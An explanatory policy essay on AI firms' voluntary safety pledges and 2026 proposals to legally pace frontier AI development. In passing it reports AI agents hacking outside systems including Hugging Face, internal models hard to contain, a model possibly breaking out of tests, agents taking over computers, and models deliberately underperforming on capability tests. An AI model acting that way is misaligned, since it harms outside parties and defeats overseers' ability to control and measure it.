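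Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start". Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) describes the Accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules and notes that several signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to independent evaluators.

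The signatories therefore gave up little and gained the president's endorsement of self-policing while Congress was considering binding audits. But the administration also changed its position. David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", and it is now harder for the White House to call a mandatory audit unreasonable in principle.

By early December, the main public result was the timetable. The task force must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4 October, when Trump announced the group, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That would make the report due at the start of February 2027, just after the companies' last deadlines.

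### Whether a broken pledge could count as deception

The Federal Trade Commission may be able to give the Accord some force. It has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive business practices, and has acted against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary data-protection programmes agreed between the United States and the EU.

To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The Accord's text helps a little because it says the controls will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, and that the companies "are committed to doing this", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. But much of the rest says only what companies "should" do, and a court would struggle to decide whether controls were "robust".

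The December dates are easier to enforce because it is clear whether a company has hired an independent auditor by 31 December. If a company falsely told customers that it had, the FTC would have a fairly ordinary case. A company that missed the deadline and admitted it would be much harder to punish, since a promise it sincerely meant to keep is not a lie. Anthropic's February change is likewise a poor target for enforcement, because the company announced what it was dropping.

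Even a successful case might cost the company little. A first finding of deception usually leads to an order to stop, without a fine. Breaking that order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking an earlier privacy order.

The FTC must also want to bring the case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the December dates. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), he has promised to enforce existing law strictly but has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that keep out competitors. The administration's 2025 AI plan told the FTC to review past cases that might burden innovation. DiResta finds in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the FTC still pursues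 companies for deceptive claims about what their AI products can do.

California's SB 53 offers a more direct route to a penalty, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking the safety framework it publishes under that law. But Anthropic meets the law's requirements through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the state probably could not fine it merely for missing a goal in the policy.

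### How companies kept earlier pledges

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including testing models before release, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting models' limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani broke the commitments into specific actions and scored each company on whether it had publicly disclosed doing them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

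These scores measure what companies disclosed, so they probably understate what companies did. A firm may guard its weights well and say nothing about it, partly because the details would help thieves. But a promise that outsiders can't check gives them little assurance, and a company that neglected its security would also have scored zero.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Twelve of the 20 companies that eventually signed had published one by mid-2025. xAI's was a draft. The company missed its own May deadline for the final version and published it in August.

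In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos graded the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company could have reached 52 per cent by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. The standard is demanding for a young industry, and the grades cover what companies wrote, not whether they followed it.

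No authority can settle disputes over such pledges. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document several weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them.

### What voluntary commitments do well

Companies can make a promise much faster than legislators can pass a law. Anthropic published its first policy two years before California enacted SB 53, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The Accord's signatories should have auditors in place a year before Illinois requires them.

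A promise can also change a company's products. Anthropic says it developed better filters against biological and chemical weapons because its policy required them before it could release stronger models. It began using them in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost, which gave legislators evidence that a developer could use such safeguards and stay in business.

Legislators have turned several of these practices into law. Anthropic credits voluntary frameworks with informing SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. It has an interest in saying so, but the laws do require the kind of document that the companies invented. The Accord's signatories also accepted that it "may make sense to codify" their four layers. Legislators drafting a later law could use the first audits to decide what auditors should test and how much access they need.

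Voluntary policies are also easier to correct than laws. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four new versions in the four and a half months after the February change. No legislature could work at that speed, and tests of AI models become outdated within months. But the same flexibility lets a company quickly remove a promise that has become expensive.

Voluntary commitments are therefore most useful for precautions that cost a company little or that it has not yet tried, and least reliable when keeping them means giving up a lead or a large amount of revenue. A pledge can also delay legislation if politicians treat it as enough. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, has called for voluntary commitments while other members of Congress propose mandatory ones.

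### Models that stay inside the company

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Both companies reportedly had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

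OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. Employees have seen models that outsiders cannot examine, though their opinions are not test results and worried staff may be more willing to talk to reporters. Managers have overlooked employees' concerns before. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's agents began hacking outside systems.

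The 2023 commitments called for testing before release and for public reports on significant new releases, so they had the same gap as a law that takes effect only on release. A developer could finish a model in January, use it to speed up its own research, and sell a stronger replacement in September. It could keep such commitments without ever having an outsider test the January model.

During those eight months, the January model could break out of a test, and a thief or a malicious employee could misuse it. It could also influence how the company trains the next model. The developer can move faster than its rivals, while outsiders bear part of the danger and cannot use the product. This can be worse for them than a release, although keeping a model internal keeps it away from most criminals.

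Anthropic's new policy partly closes the gap. It covers internal models that could pose significant risks beyond those of the company's public models, and Anthropic must publish a discussion of such a model within 30 days of deciding that it qualifies. But Anthropic makes that decision, and the policy automatically includes only models it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If its researchers still directed part of the work, the company could use a much stronger model for months before it had to tell the public anything.

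## The companies' calls for legal limits on pace

According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in November 2026 that a single company dropping its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. He wanted Congress to pass a law. Since June, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also asked for outside limits on frontier developers. Their early proposals were about testing before release, while later ones from Anthropic and OpenAI were about how fast and how far companies should develop AI.

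### From disclosure to prior approval

In 2024 Anthropic objected to a bill that let California act against a developer before its model did any harm. Two years later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for a stronger federal power. He wanted AI rules to resemble those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified outsider would test each model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four dangers and protect companies from political favouritism.

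He explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have burdened companies and missed the real risks. Anthropic's Mythos model had since shown that AI could threaten cybersecurity. His explanation fits what the company told California in 2024, when it said safety methods were too immature for a state agency to prescribe. But Anthropic had also grown enormously and could now meet a testing requirement far more easily.

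OpenAI and Google published their own federal frameworks that month, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's framework gave far more detail on preempting state laws than on the thresholds, the measurements or the bodies that would assess models. If Congress had enacted it as written, it could have overridden state laws before the federal system was working.

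The companies also had a commercial reason to want clear rules. Anthropic had to negotiate for two and a half weeks, without an established procedure, to release the models that June's export controls had taken offline. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same controls, at first restricted GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the crackdown on Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

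In July, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman each published a plan. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares them with Amodei's:

| Proposal | Existing body it resembles | Who would judge the models | How it could stop a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | FAA | A government agency or authorised private testers | The government blocks the release from the first day |
| Hassabis, July | FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Voluntary reviews at first, perhaps compulsory approval later |
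| Altman, July | International Atomic Energy Agency | An international forum led by the United States | Loss of access to frontier models and markets |

Under Hassabis's plan, developers would share models with the new body up to 30 days before release. Independent members would hold most seats on its board, and the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea (Fortune, 2026), and Elon Musk praised it. Their support commits them to little while the reviews are voluntary.

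### From testing to slowing down

More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter in the summer asking the American government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Altman said "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

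In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that he feared a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could within six to 12 months take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

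He proposed three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states, as far as they could verify one. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Embedded evaluators have a precedent in banking, where some supervisors work inside the banks they oversee.

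Amodei thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

### Amodei's five principles

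On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law. Several news accounts, including Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, describe them in detail:

1. Risk assessment. A developer must assess the dangers before it trains a frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before release.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test the models, and the government can block their training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
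3. Embedded evaluators. Outsiders with employee-like access check whether the company does what it says.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement. A company must wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build a more capable one.
5. Pacing. The authorities can block the training or use of a model that passes a capability threshold if its safeguards have not improved to match.

In June, Amodei asked for a power over deployment. The November version also covers training and internal use, so it could apply to unreleased models like the one that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face.

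Amodei also wanted the federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he opposed any weakening of existing liability. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as writing that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic would therefore face the new rules on top of its present legal risks.

The waiting period limits how many generations of models can build on one another. Even if a company could train a new model in a day, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. A company that needs four months for each generation would lose less, because its researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. The rule would constrain developers most if AI shortened the cycle to weeks, which is the danger Amodei has in mind. The rule would not limit how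 much more capable each generation could be than the last.

### OpenAI's thresholds and its measure of intelligence

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed two principles for shared standards. The first is that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should exceed human intelligence only within limits that change over time, even if developers succeed in aligning it. The second is that developers should pass each capability threshold only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards.

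The first principle is more restrictive than anything on Amodei's list, because it would limit even AI that is well aligned. But Altman and Brockman don't call for a law or say who would set the thresholds, judge the safeguards or punish a company that went ahead anyway. They leave it to "society" to decide how far superintelligence should surpass people.

They want the test for the first threshold to be monitorability, meaning how well people can monitor what a model is doing. They suggest measuring capability by combining other evaluations with perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed on 22 November in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

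Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, its loss is −ln(p). Log-perplexity is the average loss over a large body of text, so a lower score is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Pachocki reports scores on OpenAI's internal code. The probabilities below are calculated from those scores, assuming he uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

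| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki associates with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that none will pass until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the software that monitors models' written reasoning. He did not set the first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

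He admits four weaknesses:

- Developers train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- The score doesn't correspond to any task people care about.
- It misses improvements made after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Written reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. Close to it, a tiny improvement could mean a large jump in ability.

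The third weakness is serious for a legal limit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A perplexity limit that allowed GPT-4 would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between. Outsiders also can't reproduce a score that depends on a company's private code.

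Still, perplexity improves on a common measure, the count of computing operations, because it captures many of the efficiency gains that the count misses. These gains let a developer train a better model with the same computation. Publishing the scores also showed OpenAI's competitors how fast it was advancing.

### A cap on risk

In August, AI Futures Project proposed limiting danger directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's operations will cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period. The government would average their estimates and require each company's average to stay below a cap. A safety case, a structured argument that the company's precautions are good enough, would support each assessment.

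AI Futures Project gives the example of capping each company's risk of causing a catastrophe at 1 per cent a month. Three companies at that level would together reach about a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe after 17 months. The group calls the threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with aviation, where the FAA allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It chose 1 per cent as a rough estimate of what the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China.

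| | Amodei, November | Altman and Brockman, November | AI Futures Project, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Speed of self-improvement, and capability without matching safeguards | Capability without sufficient safeguards | Estimated risk |
| Number offered | Wait of 60 to 90 days | None | 1% a month, as an example |
| Who checks | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Not stated | Several outside assessors |
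| Who enforces | Government | Not stated | Government |

Under a risk cap, a company benefits from any precaution that works. It could keep developing stronger models if it switched to a slower but safer method, whereas a fixed waiting period would delay careful and careless companies alike. But the cap requires assessors to estimate the risk of an event that has never happened, while the companies press them for a low estimate. An official could also use these estimates to punish a disfavoured company, which would be harder with a uniform limit on computing.

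For this reason AI Futures Project also proposes simpler rules. One would require companies to devote at least 70 per cent of their computing power to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research that they publish. Another, a much stricter version of Amodei's waiting period, would bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training.

### Two pauses

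OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have already slowed down to their own disadvantage. Altman and Brockman write that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". They don't say how long the pause lasted, which models it covered or what had to improve before work resumed. The September pause followed an earlier one in July, after the Hugging Face attack.

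Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if dissatisfied with its progress in January, and has put new frontier releases on hold until it can better detect misuse.

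The delay applies to one stage of one model, so Anthropic can still improve and use its existing models. The company is also testing a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help with research on future ones, with an exception for safety work. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations a year to build on one another, compared with four to six under the law Amodei wants.

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not when it starts or stops training one. They also can't tell whether a company would have delayed anyway, for example because its chips arrived late. Embedded evaluators could check the training records. Under the September plan, they could visit offices, use internal systems and publish their findings independently, subject to limited confidentiality, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*. Both companies have promised this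 access, but Mowshowitz reports that neither provides all of it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

Google shows less sign of restraint. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases are consistent with Hassabis's plan, which is for a slowdown that binds everyone. But Anthropic's delay put it at a disadvantage while Google kept releasing models.

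### The case against the companies

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Many critics suspect regulatory capture. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a certification process requires, and a start-up does not. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued in response to the November essay that such rules let incumbents write the terms and keep out new competitors.

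Anthropic replies that its rules would exempt small companies. The framework it published in June covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. This answers the complaint for ordinary start-ups, but not for a well-funded newcomer that spends over $1 billion a year on research before it has many customers, which is the kind of company most likely to threaten the leaders.

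A limit on capability also hurts the leaders in one respect, because it lets followers catch up. The capture argument is stronger against Hassabis's plan, which would cover open models and foreign ones. If compulsory testing kept a free Chinese model out of the American market, start-ups that depended on it might have to pay Google or one of its rivals instead.

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never about controlling the officials who could switch it off. That is unfair to Amodei's June essay, in which he asks for protection against arbitrary decisions. But such protections are hard to write, and a company that has spent billions on a model would be exposed to pressure from anyone who could block it.

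A legal agreement to slow down could also work like a cartel. Suppose three developers each spend $10 billion a year trying to overtake one another, then agree to halve that spending. Each saves $5 billion and may lose no customers, because its rivals have slowed down too. Customers get worse products, and the companies would profit even if the danger were imaginary. The best answer is to let a public authority set the limit and to allow companies to discuss safety but not prices or product plans. Many economic arguments for pacing depend on the same fact, that a developer loses less by slowing down with its rivals than by slowing down alone. In Gan's model, a common rule also reduces the danger far more than one company's restraint does.

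Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, claims that the bodies likely to evaluate AI belong to a network tied to Anthropic by funding, friendship and marriage. The conclusion that Anthropic would control them goes beyond the evidence. One of Anthropic's own intrusions came to light while the company was gathering records for the evaluator METR, which would be unlikely if Anthropic controlled METR. But evaluators who share a company's outlook may miss the same things it does. A common fund like the one proposed for state audits would reduce the problem, especially if a regulator also chose the evaluators.

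The timing of the essays has also drawn suspicion. Amodei published the first while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and the second shortly after it had done so. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before the second essay. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that they rose about 9 per cent, to more than $100, on the day it was published. Investors may have welcomed the prospect of rules that slow Anthropic's rivals, but a one-day rise in the share price can't establish Amodei's motives. He also announced that the company's next product would be late, which is an unusual way to raise a share price, and he had testified in favour of regulation in 2023.

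Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he values the technology's benefits and believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every country. The answer would show how much of his objection depends on China.

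### Antitrust, the president and China

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, including agreements to restrict output, as illegal whatever their purpose. A coordinated pause could fall into this category, according to an analysis in Lawfare. The analysis discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves.

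In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warns that fear of such cases may deter cooperation even when it would benefit the public. Another article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could create a safe harbour like the one that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Federal officials could also announce that they will weigh the benefits of honest safety research before condemning it. Amodei wants limited exemptions of this kind. A legal limit on pace would largely avoid the problem, because companies that obey it have not made an agreement with one another.

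President Trump is a bigger obstacle to such a law. According to InfoCom, he has argued for lighter rules because China could catch up, and has warned that strict ones could slow American progress. If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. Even with every Democrat in the new Congress, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. But his administration is not united. Bloomberg reported in July that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator similar to FINRA.

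Competition with China limits how long the United States could slow down alone. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because Chinese companies learn much from American models and methods. They would have less to copy during a slowdown, and could steal less if American developers improved their security. Amodei wants to lengthen the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and ending its remote access to data centres. These measures would give the United States more time, but could also make China less willing to agree to a limit of its own. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is far short of an agreement on pace.

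Any limit on research is also hard to verify. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre more easily than they can tell what the chips are being used for. Under a waiting period, evaluators would have to decide whether a new model was helping to build its successor or doing exempt safety work, and much research is both. AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results of their safety research, so that a company that disguised other work as safety research would have to share that work with its competitors. A developer might also train a model to do badly on the tests that trigger a limit. If a limit applied between countries, inspectors would also have to worry about undeclared data centres.

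### What would show that the support is sincere

A developer that fears a catastrophe and one that wants to hold back its rivals could publish the same essay calling for legal limits on pace, because both gain from a rule that slows everyone. Their behaviour should differ when a rule would burden them more than others, or when they have to keep a promise that a rival has not made.

The level OpenAI wants for the first limit would help show how far it is willing to constrain itself. Its models have already reached a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects new abilities at around 0.70. An enforceable limit just above 0.70 would constrain OpenAI's own next models, while a limit of 0.50 might not affect it for years. OpenAI could also say who should enforce the limit, and whether it would accept one that didn't preempt state laws. Brockman's donations to a group that fights many AI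 rules will remain a reason to doubt OpenAI's support for limits unless that group starts backing candidates who favour them.

Anthropic has accepted in writing that states may go further and that victims may still sue. Its lobbying will show whether it defends those terms once Congress starts to bargain over them. It should also be willing to let a regulator choose its evaluators. A more immediate test comes in January, when it must decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to start training. Waiting longer while Google and OpenAI release stronger models would be strong evidence of sincerity if outside evaluators confirmed the delay. Starting on time would prove little either way unless the evaluators could publish what had improved.

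Google should be judged by whether it supports the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan as firmly as the voluntary stage, including a power to delay a Gemini model that rivals are about to match.
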